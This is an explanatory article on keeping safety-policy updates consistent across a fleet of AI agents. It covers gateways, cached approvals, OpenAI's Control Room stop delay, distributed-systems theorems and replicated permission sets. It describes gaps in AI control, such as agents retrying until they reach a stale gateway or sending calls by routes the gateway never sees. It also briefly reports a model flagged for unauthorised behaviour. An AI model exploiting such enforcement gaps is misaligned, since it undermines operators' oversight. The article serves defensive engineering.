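# Consistency guarantees for fleet-wide updates to AI safety policy

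## The fleet, its safety rules and the basic consistency guarantees

A fleet-wide safety policy update is a change to the rules that govern every AI agent an operator has running. The fleet is all the agents that the policy should govern, and an instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and tasks. For example, a company might decide that its agents may no longer send email outside the company. The new rule is recorded in one place and then has to reach every machine that allows or blocks the agents' email. Those machines are in different data centres, keep their own copies of the rules to save time, and update those copies at different moments, so for a while some agents work under the new rule and others under the old one.

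Researchers in distributed computing, which deals with programs spread over many machines, faced this problem long before there were AI agents, mostly in databases and web caches. They have defined a set of guarantees about what a copy may return while a change is still spreading. Stronger guarantees require more waiting, so an operator has reason to ask which one a particular safety rule needs. The answer depends partly on where the rule is stored.

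### Where a safety rule can live

Operators usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI lists its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For an operator changing a rule, it is more useful to group safeguards by what must be changed: the model's weights, its system prompt, the classifiers around it, or the permissions at a tool gateway.

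Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold its dispositions. To change a rule in the weights, the developer trains the model further, tests the result and deploys the new model to every instance. This takes weeks or months, and it produces a tendency rather than a rule that anyone can look up. OpenAI had a problem at this layer in September 2026, when it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

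OpenAI could still hold that model back, but a developer that has published a model's weights for download cannot alter or recall the copies on other people's machines. It can publish a better version, but that update reaches a fleet only if the fleet's operator chooses to install it.

The system prompt is the text that an operator places at the start of the model's context. Editing it takes minutes, but the edit reaches an instance only when the software around the model next builds a context, so a long-running instance can continue for hours with the text it started from. Prompts are also weak as enforcement, because the model may not follow them. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safeguard on 300 test cases of agent actions. Instructions in the prompt blocked none of the attacks, the same result as using no safeguard.

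Input and output classifiers are separate models that screen what goes into the main model and what comes out. An operator can retrain a classifier, which takes days or more, or edit its categories and thresholds, which can take minutes. Either way, the new version must then reach every server that runs it. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier of this kind, blocked 77.91% of the attacks in the same comparison and stopped no harmless actions. Its block rate fell to 53.49% when it also received context.

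A gateway is an enforcement point outside the model that checks each tool call against the policy and allows or refuses it. In OpenAgentFlow, a rule is a short database record that lists what to match (the type of action, its target, the source of the data), the decision, and a reason for the audit log. Once an administrator installs a rule in the central store, it applies without any change to agents, models or prompts. In the designers' own test cases, the full system blocked 95.35% of attacks and wrongly stopped 7.81% of harmless actions. On an outside benchmark of 1,220 cases, it caught 96.59% of unsafe actions, while Llama Guard caught 20.17%. Chen and colleagues also tested 30 cases in which the policy changed after deployment. The system handled 27 correctly, and the three failures came from rules that matched edge cases badly rather than from rules that failed to arrive.

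That last result covers one shared enforcement point, so it leaves open how fast a rule reaches many of them. Documented products differ a great deal here:

- For Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic has the software fetch centrally managed policy at startup and poll for changes hourly. A running interactive session therefore picks up a new permission rule within an hour, according to Anthropic's *server managed settings*.
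- The Claude desktop app re-checks its managed configuration every 10 minutes by default. For most settings Anthropic then has the app ask for a restart, and insist on one after 24 hours.
- Comet's *Roll out cost policies*, a guide to spending rules for coding agents, gives about 5 minutes for a machine in active use. An idle machine catches up moments after its owner starts work again, and some settings wait for the next session.
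- OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central stop system for the company's research infrastructure, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The discussion that follows mostly concerns the gateway, because it is the only layer where rules are both exact and quick to change. However, a gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If an agent can reach the mail server by another route, no gateway update can apply the policy to the calls it sends that way.

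### An example fleet

All the arithmetic uses one invented fleet. It has 12,000 instances behind 24 gateways in three regions, with the load spread evenly. Each instance makes one guarded tool call every two seconds. One call in a hundred is an outbound email, meaning an email to an address outside the operator's organisation.

| | Whole fleet | One region | One gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways | 24 | 8 | 1 |
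| Instances | 12,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Guarded calls per second | 6,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Outbound emails per second | 60 | 20 | 2.5 |

The operator numbers each complete state of its policy, and the number rises with every change. Version 41 allows outbound email and denies access to a shared calendar. Version 42 forbids email to outside addresses and allows the agents to read the calendar. The update therefore contains one prohibition and one permission. A prohibition is a rule that forbids an action and overrides any permission for it. A permission is a rule that allows an action the gateway would otherwise refuse.

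A gateway that switches to version 42 a minute late lets 150 forbidden emails through. With the calendar, the same delay means that some agents are refused a read, which they can try again later.

### The path of one update

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reduces fleet governance to one function, which a policy engine evaluates before each proposed action. The function takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and shared governance state, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Because the function is deterministic, two gateways that run the same code on the same call can disagree only if their inputs differ. During an update, the input that differs is the copy of the policy.

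Version 42 starts at the policy source, the authoritative store where the operator records every change first. It is then copied to a store in each region, so that a gateway in Singapore doesn't have to query a database in Virginia. Each gateway loads the rules from its regional store into its own memory, because it has to check 250 calls a second and an agent is waiting on each one. In OpenAgentFlow, 99% of checks against explicit rules finished within about a tenth of a millisecond, so nearly all the delay in an update comes from copying the rules.

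Suppose that three seconds after the administrator records version 42, the stores in the first two regions have it but the third region's store does not, so all eight gateways in the third region still allow outbound email. The second region is fully up to date. In the first, seven gateways have reloaded their rules and the eighth has not. Nine of the 24 gateways are therefore still using version 41, and together they pass 22.5 forbidden emails a second. If one gateway in the first region refuses an instance's email, the instance may retry, reach the eighth gateway and succeed. The divergence window is the time from when the change is recorded at the policy source until the last gateway enforces it.

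Some systems add a further copy because they store the results of earlier checks as well as the rules. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one such system, OpenAI's Control Room. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job is still authorised to run, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked it as terminated. But authorisation results are cached, so the engine may rely on an earlier approval for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

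A copy of the policy can also stay in force after it loses its connection to the source. Claude Code has a diagnostic command that reports whether the last fetch of managed settings failed and, if it did, whether a cached policy still applies. Administrators can avoid the fetch by placing the policy in a file on each developer's device, an option that Anthropic's *managed settings* describes alongside the server route. Changing the policy then means changing the file on each device.

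The last copy of the policy is in the agent's context. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that generates a policy for each task, checks every proposed tool call against it, and appends it to the agent's context so that the agent can plan calls that will pass. If a fleet works this way and the gateway moves to version 42 first, the agent keeps drafting emails that the gateway refuses, and may never try the calendar because the old policy in its context forbids it. This wastes work, but no forbidden email is sent. If the context changes first, the agent has the new instruction, but nothing enforces it until the gateway is updated too.

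### What the copies can guarantee

Computer scientists treat a replicated policy as a shared object. Recording a change is a write, and a gateway's check is a read. *Auditable Shared Objects* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) discusses allow lists and deny lists as shared objects through which designated managers grant and revoke access. The guarantees below define which values a read may return. In each example, gateway A is in the first region and gateway B is in the second. The administrator submits version 42 at 12:00:00 and receives confirmation at 12:00:02.

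Linearizability is the strongest of these guarantees. Herlihy and Wing defined it in *Linearizability* as the illusion that each operation takes effect at a single instant between its start and its end. More formally, Attiya and colleagues require that all the completed operations, and perhaps some unfinished ones, can be arranged in a single sequence that keeps the order of any two operations that did not overlap and in which every result is correct for an object used by one party at a time. For a policy, correct means that each check returns the version most recently written.

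Under this definition, a check that starts at B at 12:00:03 must refuse the outbound email, because the update had finished by then. A check that runs at 12:00:01 overlaps with the update and may allow or refuse the email. But once a check at A has finished with a refusal under version 42, any check that starts afterwards at B must also refuse it. The definition does not limit how long the update takes. The operator can meet it by sending every check to the policy source, or by having all 24 gateways stop answering from version 41 before any of them answers from version 42. Both methods involve coordination, which is communication that a component must wait for before it may act.

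*Eventual consistency* requires no waiting. It guarantees that all copies agree some time after updates stop, with no limit on how long that takes. B could go on allowing outbound email until 12:05, or until next Thursday, without breaking the guarantee. An operator that changes its policy every day may never have the pause in updates that the guarantee depends on. Eventual consistency is still good enough for many purposes. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) uses the standard example of Amazon's shopping cart, where servers receive a customer's additions in different orders and do not coordinate, but still end up with the same cart.

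*Causal order* requires every copy to apply one change before another if the first could have influenced the second. Independent changes may arrive in any order, and there is no limit on how late a change may arrive. Suppose the operator splits the update in two, first forbidding outbound email and then, because email is now blocked, allowing calendar reads. Under causal order, B may be an hour behind on both changes, but it may never permit calendar reads while it still allows outbound email. Without causal order, B could permit both, and an agent there could read the calendar and email its contents to a stranger.

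A *partition* is a fault in which some components cannot exchange messages with others. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), model it as the loss of every message between two groups of machines, and note that any pattern of lost messages counts as a temporary partition. In the example, A can reach the policy source and B cannot. Without a clock, B cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so when it receives nothing from the source, it cannot determine whether the policy is unchanged or version 42 is out.

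*Bounded staleness* guarantees that no copy in use is older than a stated limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, B may still allow an outbound email at 12:00:20, but at 12:00:40 it must either hold version 42 or stop answering from its copy. In the worst case, every gateway is late by the full 30 seconds and the fleet sends 1,800 forbidden emails, a figure the operator can calculate in advance.

The words "in use" distinguish bounded staleness from Delayed-t consistency, a similar guarantee defined by Gilbert and Lynch. Delayed-t consistency requires old values to disappear once messages have flowed without loss for longer than a time t, so time when the network is down doesn't count. If B loses contact for an hour, it may apply version 41 for the whole hour, which means 9,000 emails at 2.5 a second. Bounded staleness doesn't allow this. A vendor's promise that changes arrive "within 30 seconds"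 could mean either guarantee, and an operator should find out which.

Two theorems limit what any design can achieve. The first is CAP, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. People often quote it as "pick two of three", which is looser than what Gilbert and Lynch proved. Their theorem is that, in an asynchronous network, no algorithm can implement a read/write data object that guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which messages are lost. Each term has a narrow meaning:

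- In an asynchronous network the machines have no clocks and act only on the messages they receive and their own computation.
- Availability means that every request to a machine that has not failed eventually gets a response, however long that takes.
- Atomic consistency is another name for linearizability.
- A fair execution is one in which no component that could take a step is held up for ever.

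The same paper proves that the impossibility remains even when every machine has a timer and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. With timers, however, a system can return current data whenever all messages arrive, and stale data only when some are lost. The theorem applies to a gateway that has lost contact with the policy source, so its operator has to decide beforehand which property to give up.

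The second theorem, CALM ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), is that a program can produce consistent results on many machines without coordination if, and only if, further input never overturns a conclusion it has already reached. The original CAP proof covered only linearizable read/write objects, though engineers came to cite it as a general law of distributed systems. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) connects the two theorems by showing that consistency and availability conflict only for tasks that fail a generalised version of the CALM condition.

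## Sorting the change: why permissions merge and prohibitions do not

Whether an update meets the CALM condition depends on how a gateway turns the rules it has received into a decision. In version 42, the gateways can adopt the calendar permission one at a time, in any order, without allowing something they should have refused, but the same is not true of the email prohibition.

### The policy as a function

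Suppose the policy source sends out each rule as a separate statement and never edits a statement afterwards. Let G be the set of actions for which a gateway has received a permission, and D the set for which it has received a prohibition. The gateway refuses any action that no permission covers. If the policy consisted of permissions only, the rule would be

allowed = G

and each new permission could only add to the allowed set. (Some permissions are harmless singly and dangerous together, and those need separate treatment.) Hellerstein and Alvaro define a program P as monotonic if, whenever an input S is contained in a larger input T, the output P(S) is contained in P(T). A policy made up of permissions passes this test. Once prohibitions override permissions, the rule becomes

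allowed = G minus D

which grows with G but shrinks as D grows, so it fails the test. A revocation, the withdrawal of an earlier permission, has the same effect as a prohibition. Since nobody edits old statements, the operator can't take the action out of G and has to add it to D instead. Storage engineers call a marker of this kind a tombstone.

Two gateways, A and B, receive the update's two statements in opposite orders. Both start with the email permission from version 41. At that point, the calendar is closed only because no permission covers it.

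| | A receives | A then allows | B receives | B then allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | email permission | email | email permission | email |
| First message | email prohibition | nothing | calendar permission | email, calendar |
| Second message | calendar permission | calendar | email prohibition | calendar |

Both gateways end with the same policy, and neither had to wait for the other. But suppose the two messages arrive ten seconds apart. In that time, A refuses calendar reads that it will soon allow, and an agent that retries after the permission arrives gets through. B meanwhile passes outbound email at 2.5 a second, so 25 emails have already been delivered when the prohibition arrives.

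The gateways agree at the end only because they keep permissions and prohibitions as two growing sets. If each message instead set a value ("email: allowed" or "email: forbidden"), the outcome would depend on which message arrived last. A gateway that received a delayed copy of the old permission after the prohibition would keep allowing email indefinitely. Hellerstein and Alvaro classify plain assignment as non-monotonic for this reason.

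They describe the same remedy for deletions from Amazon's shopping cart. If the servers store deletions in a second growing set, separate from the additions, the order of arrival still doesn't matter. It does matter for checkout, because if a checkout message reaches a server before some of the updates, the purchase goes through without them. In a later design, the customer's browser includes a list of all the updates it has sent in the checkout message, and the server delays the checkout until it has processed everything on the list.

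Sending an outbound email is the fleet's equivalent of checkout, since it turns the current contents of the sets into something final. The list works for the cart because one browser makes all the changes and can list them. It is harder to use for prohibitions because they come from an administrator, and an agent drafting an email has no record of what the administrator has issued in the last few seconds.

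### From conjecture to theorem

Hellerstein proposed CALM as a conjecture in a 2010 keynote at PODS, a conference on database theory. He suggested that a program can be eventually consistent without coordination if and only if it can be written in monotonic Datalog, a logical query language used here without negation or aggregates. The conjecture still lacked precise definitions of eventual consistency and coordination.

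Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010) defined coordination-free programs in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*. In their model, each node in a network holds part of the data, runs the same queries as every other node, sends facts to its neighbours, and emits results that it can never retract. Forbidding all messages would have been too strict, because nodes must be able to share data. They therefore called a program coordination-free if, for every input, there is at least one way of spreading the data over the nodes so that they produce the complete answer before reading any message. Any messages the program sends under other arrangements serve to move data between nodes.

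Using this definition, Ameloot and colleagues proved that coordination-free programs compute exactly the monotone queries. The conjecture as worded was false, because Datalog cannot express some monotone queries, but the link between coordination and monotonicity held.

One direction of the proof is short and applies almost unchanged to a gateway. Suppose a node emits an answer from its own data without reading a message. If more facts are then added, all on a different node, the first node still has the same data and no message to read, so it emits the same answer. It can't retract that answer, and the program must give the same result however the data is spread, so the answer must also be correct for the larger set of facts. A coordination-free program can therefore compute only answers that stay correct when facts are added. In the gateway case, the answer is "this email may go" and the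 added fact is a prohibition that has reached gateway A but not gateway B. B still allows the email, as it would if the prohibition did not exist, and that answer is wrong for the larger set of facts. So no coordination-free method computes G minus D.

Ameloot and colleagues also give an example of a task that does require coordination, establishing that a set is empty when its members could be on any node. Each node that holds no members sends out its identifier, and a node may answer "empty" only after it has collected every node's identifier. Establishing that no prohibition covers an email is the same kind of task. In the example fleet, a single policy source issues every prohibition, so a gateway needs confirmation only from that source. If the operator let a security team in each of the three regions issue prohibitions independently, a gateway would need confirmation from all three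 teams.

A node also needs a list of the nodes to determine when it has received messages from all of them. Ameloot and colleagues proved that a network can compute a query without giving its nodes such a list exactly when the query is monotone. A permission can therefore spread correctly through a fleet even if nobody has a complete inventory of its gateways.

### Commitments

The 2010 proof covers database queries in one particular model of a network. Hellerstein's *Complete CALM*, written for a database systems conference in January 2027, extends the result to any system whose behaviour fits in a table. (It also covers systems with several permitted outputs for one input, and derives the version of CAP that matters when a gateway loses its connection.)

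In the simplest case, the table pairs each possible input i with exactly one output, f(i). One input extends another if it contains everything in the other, and one output extends another if it contains every claim in the other. A run is a sequence of inputs received and outputs emitted. A set of runs is consistent if, on any input that extends all of theirs, the runs can still reach a common state without contradicting anything they have emitted. The theorem, which Hellerstein calls Functional CALM, is that the runs are consistent if and only if f is monotone, meaning that f(j) extends f(i) whenever j extends i.

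The proof depends on what an emitted output rules out. If f is monotone, every later output includes the earlier ones, so emitting an output rules nothing out. The state of a run then depends only on the input it has received, and two runs with the same input are in the same state. If f is not monotone, there are inputs i and k such that k extends i but f(k) does not extend f(i). Suppose one run receives i and emits f(i), while another receives all of k and emits f(k). When the rest of k reaches the first run, the required output is f(k), which contradicts what that run has already emitted, so the two runs can never be reconciled.

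Hellerstein illustrates this with a small election. Three voters each cast one ballot, for candidate *a* or candidate *b*, and can't change it. The output is the candidate with a majority, or "no majority" if there is none. Suppose one ballot for *a* and one for *b* have arrived. If "no majority" means "none so far", the system can emit it immediately, because the third ballot will add a winner without contradicting it. If "no majority" is the final result, the third ballot would contradict it. The registrar must then close the polls before announcing anything, so that a late ballot doesn't count.

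Closing the polls is what Hellerstein calls a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that removes possible outcomes whose content no remaining outcome includes. Locks and consensus protocols enforce commitments. Both versions of the election have the same ballots and the same results in the table, so whether the system needs a commitment depends only on whether its output is provisional or final.

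In the email example, let i contain only the email permission, and let k contain both the permission and the prohibition. Then f(i) allows email and f(k) allows nothing. Since k extends i but f(k) does not extend f(i), f is not monotone. "Allow" therefore requires a commitment that no prohibition will take effect before the email is sent. The policy source could ensure this by holding back new prohibitions until then.

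A gateway that answers from its own copy makes no such arrangement. Hellerstein discusses a data structure with the same flaw, the two-phase set, which stores additions and deletions separately and merges copies by taking the union of each. The stored state always converges, but a query for "additions minus deletions" can return an item that someone has already deleted elsewhere. The answer would stay correct only if the structure blocked the deletion, which it doesn't do. A policy's allowed set is the result of the same query, with permissions as the additions and prohibitions as the deletions.

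The contradiction matters because nobody can undo the email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats the effect of a revocation as depending on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads. Once an agent has submitted a request to a service, cancelling its credential does not cancel the request, and no revocation can recall information that a recipient already has.

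An operator wouldn't count an email as a violation if it left before the prohibition existed. The model can reflect that if its input includes the order of events. Suppose the policy source numbers every change and every check in a single sequence. A check that comes before the prohibition then correctly returns "allow". But a gateway that looks only at its own copy of the policy can't determine where its check belongs in the sequence. It can answer "allowed under version 41", and that will remain true, but it doesn't settle whether the mail server should send the email now.

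Numbering the policy versions at the source is not enough, because it orders the changes relative to each other but not relative to an email. In Hellerstein's account of replicated databases, a log fixes the order of all commands, and the copies of the database behind it then need no further coordination. A fleet could achieve this only by sending both its policy changes and its checks through the log. In the example, the log would have to handle 6,000 checks a second, or 60 if the operator included only the checks on outbound email.

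### Refusing on partial information

Lists of prohibitions do merge, so it is a little misleading to say that prohibitions don't. The set of prohibitions, D, only grows, so two gateways can combine their copies by taking the union. A gateway that learns of a prohibition from a neighbour can enforce it immediately, without checking whether it is the latest update. Only "allow" answers cause trouble, because they depend on a prohibition *not* having been issued.

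| Answer to a call | What it relies on | What could overturn it | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because a prohibition covers the action | One prohibition that the gateway holds | Nothing, as long as prohibitions stay in force | No |
| Refuse, because no permission covers the action | No permission so far | A permission that arrives later | No, if the agent can try again |
| Allow | A permission that the gateway holds, and the absence of any prohibition | A prohibition that arrives later | Yes, if the action is irreversible |

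Hellerstein and Alvaro explain the difference with two routine tasks in distributed systems, both of which search a graph whose edges are stored across many machines. One is to find deadlocks, where several transactions are each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. Any machine that finds a closed loop of waiting transactions can declare a deadlock at once, since further edges can't break the loop. The other is to find garbage, meaning objects in memory that no chain of references leads to any more. A machine that finds no chain may be missing an edge stored elsewhere, in which case deleting the object would destroy live data. Refusing an action under a prohibition is like declaring a deadlock, because one piece of evidence is enough, while allowing an action is like deleting an object, because the machine may be missing a prohibition stored elsewhere.

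*FAVA* (2026), a permission checker for agents, has the same property. It represents an agent's situation as a graph of data, dependencies and the evidence for them, and checks each proposed action against a list of forbidden flows, such as secret data going to the network. If the policy and the set of required capabilities are fixed, an action rejected on one graph is also rejected on every larger graph. An update changes the policy rather than the evidence, but the logic is the same. FAVA has to exclude certain events from what counts as growth, including the sanitising of sensitive data, because sanitised data may be safe to send and such an event could turn a refusal into an approval.

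Operators therefore need to handle cached refusals and cached approvals differently. A gateway can keep a refusal based on a prohibition for as long as the prohibition stands, but it can't safely keep an approval, as the delay in OpenAI's Control Room shows.

The difficulty is more acute in systems with no central policy source. *GUARDTs* (2026), on access control for data replicated among many parties, cites a study of file systems that keep working during a partition. The study found that these file systems can't enforce the standard Unix access rules unless all machines share a single order of events. *GUARDTs* uses this finding to support its own conclusion that revocations need more nuanced semantics when reads and writes happen at the same time.

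### Allow lists and deny lists

Frey, Gestin and Raynal (2023) found a similar asymmetry by a different method in *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects*. They used *consensus number* to measure how much agreement between machines an allow list or a deny list requires.

In a consensus problem, each of several processes proposes a value, and all must agree on one of the proposed values. The consensus number of a type of object is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using objects of that type and ordinary shared memory. *The consensus number of a shift register equals its width* (2025) defines it this way and requires the solution to be wait-free, meaning that each process finishes in a finite number of its own steps even if others stop. In *A Simple Object that Spans the Whole Consensus Hierarchy* (2018), memory that supports only reading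 and writing has consensus number 1. Test-and-set, an instruction that sets a flag and returns its old value, has consensus number 2. Compare-and-swap, which replaces a value only if it is still what the caller expected, can solve consensus for any number of processes.

The AllowList of Frey and colleagues has three operations. A manager can append a value to authorise it. A process can try to prove that a value is authorised, and succeeds only if a manager has appended it. Any process can also read the record of successful proofs and who made them. In the DenyList, appending a value revokes it, and a proof succeeds unless the value is on the list. The DenyList also requires anti-flickering, which means that once a proof about a value has failed, every later proof about that value must fail too, whichever process attempts it. Frey and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that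 a user who regains access after a refusal threatens the system, while a delay in granting access does not.

The AllowList has consensus number 1 because it can be built from reads and writes. Each manager writes to its own slot in a shared array, and a process proves that a value is on the list by taking a snapshot of the whole array and finding the value there. The DenyList has consensus number k, where k is the number of processes that may attempt proofs.

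To show that k is not an overestimate, Frey and colleagues use a deny list to solve consensus among k processes:

1. Each process writes down its proposal and tries to prove the value 0, which is not revoked at the start.
2. It then revokes 0 and keeps trying to prove it until a proof fails.
3. From that point anti-flickering guarantees that no proof of 0 can succeed, so the record of successful proofs about 0 no longer changes.
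4. Every process reads this same record, uses the same fixed rule to pick one process from it, and adopts that process's proposal.

For the other direction, they build a deny list out of objects that solve consensus for k processes.

A deny list needs this much coordination because a process can pause between checking the list and acting on the result. Revoked values only accumulate, so a later check finds at least as many as an earlier one, but the results may be recorded in a different order from the checks. A process can find no revocation, pause, and record its successful proof after another process's proof has already failed. The same pause does no harm with an allow list, because the authorisation is still there when the process resumes. In the fleet, the pause is the time between gateway B approving an email and the email being sent.

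Frey and colleagues attribute the whole difference in consensus number to anti-flickering, and their proof also depends on an exact record of the successful proofs. So they have not shown that every deny list needs consensus. A deny list needs it if refusals must be final across all the gateways, but an operator who can tolerate gateway B letting through an email that gateway A refused can run one without it. CALM applies more broadly because it derives the asymmetry from the form of the policy function, without assuming that flickering is unacceptable.

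Only the components that carry out the checks have to agree, and k is the number of those components. In the example fleet, they are the 24 gateways, not the 12,000 agent instances. The operator can reduce k to 1 for email by routing all outbound email through one gateway, so that no two gateways can disagree about it. The email load would be 60 a second, well below the 250 calls a second that each gateway already handles. Hellerstein makes the corresponding point about commitments: if only one participant may make a given choice, it can do so without consulting the others. However, the prohibition still has to reach that gateway from the policy source, and the whole fleet loses outbound email if the gateway fails.

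Systems often coordinate more widely than they need to. Frey and colleagues discuss Sovrin, a digital identity system in which a user must show that a credential has not been revoked. Only the user and the party checking the credential are involved, so the deny list has consensus number 2. Sovrin stores its revocations on a blockchain, which synchronises every machine in the network, even though agreement between pairs would be enough.

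The result also covers revoking permissions. Frey and colleagues consider an allow list with an operation for removing entries. If the managers begin by putting every possible value on the list, removing a value does exactly what appending one to a deny list does. An allow list with removal therefore also has consensus number k. If an operator ever intends to withdraw a permission, it can't avoid the problem by expressing its policy purely as permissions.

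Anti-flickering alone is weaker than most operators would want, because a finite number of proofs may still succeed after a revocation, with no limit fixed in advance. Attiya and colleagues define a stricter version, the *immediate* deny list, in which every proof that comes after a revocation fails. They build it from auditable registers, which are memory cells that record who has read them. Each process has one register, initially set to "true", and revokes access by setting it to "false". To prove its access, a process reads all the other registers, and the proof fails if any of them contains "false". Reading a register automatically leaves a record, so the check and its log entry happen in one step, with no gap between them.

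When n processes can both revoke and prove, the immediate deny list has consensus number n, the same as the anti-flickering one, so its stricter guarantee needs no stronger agreement. The immediate list can even take fewer steps, because the number of steps in its construction depends on the number of processes and resources, while in the earlier construction by Frey and colleagues it grows with the number of operations ever performed.

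### What the theorems leave out

None of these results covers timing. Frey and colleagues assume an asynchronous system. Hellerstein notes that consistency in his sense guarantees only that a common state exists, and that reaching it depends on message delivery and on the algorithm. Hellerstein and Alvaro state that their notion of consistency does not guarantee how recent an answer is. So neither eventual consistency nor the absence of coordination guarantees that an update will be fast.

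CALM also doesn't account for how late a prohibition takes effect. If every gateway applies the email prohibition one second late, the fleet sends 60 forbidden emails, compared with about 5.2 million if every gateway is a day late. CALM classifies both designs as inconsistent, but an operator may be willing to accept a one-second delay so that gateways never have to wait. Operators can use clocks to enforce such a limit, for instance through leases, which are permissions that lapse unless the source renews them.

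The theorems also treat all contradictions the same, regardless of how much harm they do. Hellerstein and Alvaro suggest that compensating for an inconsistency is sometimes better than preventing it. Their example is an online shop that accepts an order without confirming the stock, then sends an apology and a coupon if the item has run out. An operator can do something similar with reversible actions. If an agent adds a calendar entry under an outdated permission, a clean-up job can delete it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists disclosures to outsiders among the effects that no compensating action can undo, so for outbound email, prevention is worth the delay.

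### When refusing is the dangerous answer

The argument so far assumes that a wrongful refusal does little harm, which is not always true. A bank's new policy version might permit its agents to freeze an account when they detect a theft in progress. A gateway that is one minute behind would refuse the freeze, and the thief could empty the account. Frey and colleagues reason that a late authorisation leaves the system in the same state as before. This is true of the access-control system, but by then the account has lost its money.

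Hellerstein's election example shows how to handle this case. If "refuse" means "not yet", a later permission adds to the answer without contradicting it, and the gateway needs no commitment. If the refusal is final because a second attempt would come too late, it resembles the announcement that nobody has won. Neither "allow" nor "refuse" extends the other, and a gateway can't safely give either answer while a statement that would change it may still be on the way, so a permission for such an action must be as fresh as a prohibition.

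So the operator has to look beyond a rule's wording and ask which answers have irreversible effects, and whether those answers rely on the absence of a statement that may not have arrived yet. For most tool calls only "allow" meets both conditions, but for the frozen account "refuse" does too.

Operators can often avoid the problem by issuing permissions early, since a permission issued early enough can spread safely at any speed. The bank can grant permission to freeze accounts weeks before any theft, and limit it to accounts with an active fraud alert so that it does little harm in the meantime. Permissions that nobody could have foreseen needing still have to spread as fast as a prohibition.

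## Changes that are neither plain permissions nor plain prohibitions

Version 42 separates cleanly into a permission and a prohibition, but many updates don't. An operator may want to restore a permission it withdrew last month, cap the number of emails instead of forbidding them, or replace a classifier. The two growing sets G and D handle these cases incorrectly or not at all.

### Granting, revoking and granting again

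Under the rule allowed = G minus D, a revocation is permanent. Suppose the security team fixes the fault that led to the email prohibition, and the operator wants its agents to send outbound email again. A new permission has no effect, because email is already in G and no message can remove it from D.

Database designers had the same problem with ordinary sets and developed *conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) to deal with it. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018), any copy of a CRDT can accept a change without coordinating with the others, and two copies that have received the same changes always reach the same state.

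The simplest example is the grow-only set, whose elements can't be removed. G and D are both grow-only sets. *Delta State Replicated Data Types* (2016) describes a two-phase set made from two grow-only sets. It has the same structure as G minus D, so an element that has been removed can't be added back.

An observed-remove set allows removed elements to be added again. In *An optimized conflict-free replicated set* (2012), every addition carries a unique hidden token, and a removal cancels only the tokens present in the copy of the set where it is made. If the operator grants email with token 1, revokes it and grants it again, the new grant has token 2. The old revocation doesn't cover token 2, so the gateways allow email.

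This goes wrong when two administrators act at once. The example fleet has a single policy source, but suppose each regional store could accept changes. Outbound email is allowed under token 1. An administrator in the first region revokes that permission because agents are leaking customer data. At the same moment, an administrator in the second region, whose store doesn't yet hold the revocation, reissues the standard permissions for a group of agents, which allows email again under token 2. The revocation cancels only token 1, so once the stores merge, all 24 gateways allow outbound email.

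| Design | One administrator revokes email while another grants it | Someone later grants it again |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-only set | Allowed, as the set has no removals | Allowed |
| Two-phase set | Refused | Still refused |
| Observed-remove set | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remove-wins set | Refused | Allowed |
| Last-writer-wins set | Depends on the two timestamps | Allowed, if the clocks agree on the order |

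Preguiça defines these outcomes by the order of changes. One change comes before another if an administrator made the second on a copy that already held the first. Two changes are concurrent if neither comes before the other. The observed-remove set is an *add-wins* set, in which an element is present if at least one addition has no removal after it. In a *remove-wins* set, an element is present only if some addition comes after every removal.

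Add-wins is an unsafe default for permissions, though it suits a shopping cart, where the worst result is that the customer has to delete an item twice. The administrator who revoked email sees no error. Emails stop in the first region until the other region's grant arrives, and then resume, although nobody decided that a routine reissue should outweigh a leak. At the fleet's usual rate, agents send 216,000 emails in each hour before someone notices. With a remove-wins set, the gateways instead refuse email to agents that should have it. Someone then complains, and an administrator who has now seen the revocation grants access again.

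Remove-wins isn't always right, because losing a permission, such as the bank's permission to freeze accounts, could do more harm than keeping it. Preguiça describes a set with two kinds of removal, designed for chat rooms. If a user's connection drops, a concurrent reconnection should override the removal, but if the user logs out, the removal should stand. An operator could use the weaker removal for a job that clears out unused permissions and the stronger one for its security team.

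A remove-wins set also needs its messages delivered in causal order. *Remove-Win* (2019) describes a removal that reaches one copy late, after a newer addition from a copy that had already received the removal. Without causal delivery, the late removal would wrongly delete the new element.

*ACGreGate* (Weber and Bieniusa, 2018) applies the cautious principle to whole sets of permissions. An administrator writes the full set for one user and one object. If two administrators write different sets concurrently, the store keeps both, and a permission check uses their intersection. So if one writes {calendar} and the other writes {calendar, email, files}, the agents get only the calendar. The first administrator may never have thought about files, so the rule sometimes drops a grant that nobody opposed.

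In exchange, each server can decide from its own copy. On data from a university's student records system, the framework handled 1,079 operations a second, compared with 76 when a central server made every decision over a 10-millisecond network delay. Each request to the central server took 13.9 milliseconds, so 76 a second is close to the rate for sending requests one at a time. That figure probably reflects waiting more than the server's capacity, and the wait would barely slow an agent that makes one call every two seconds.

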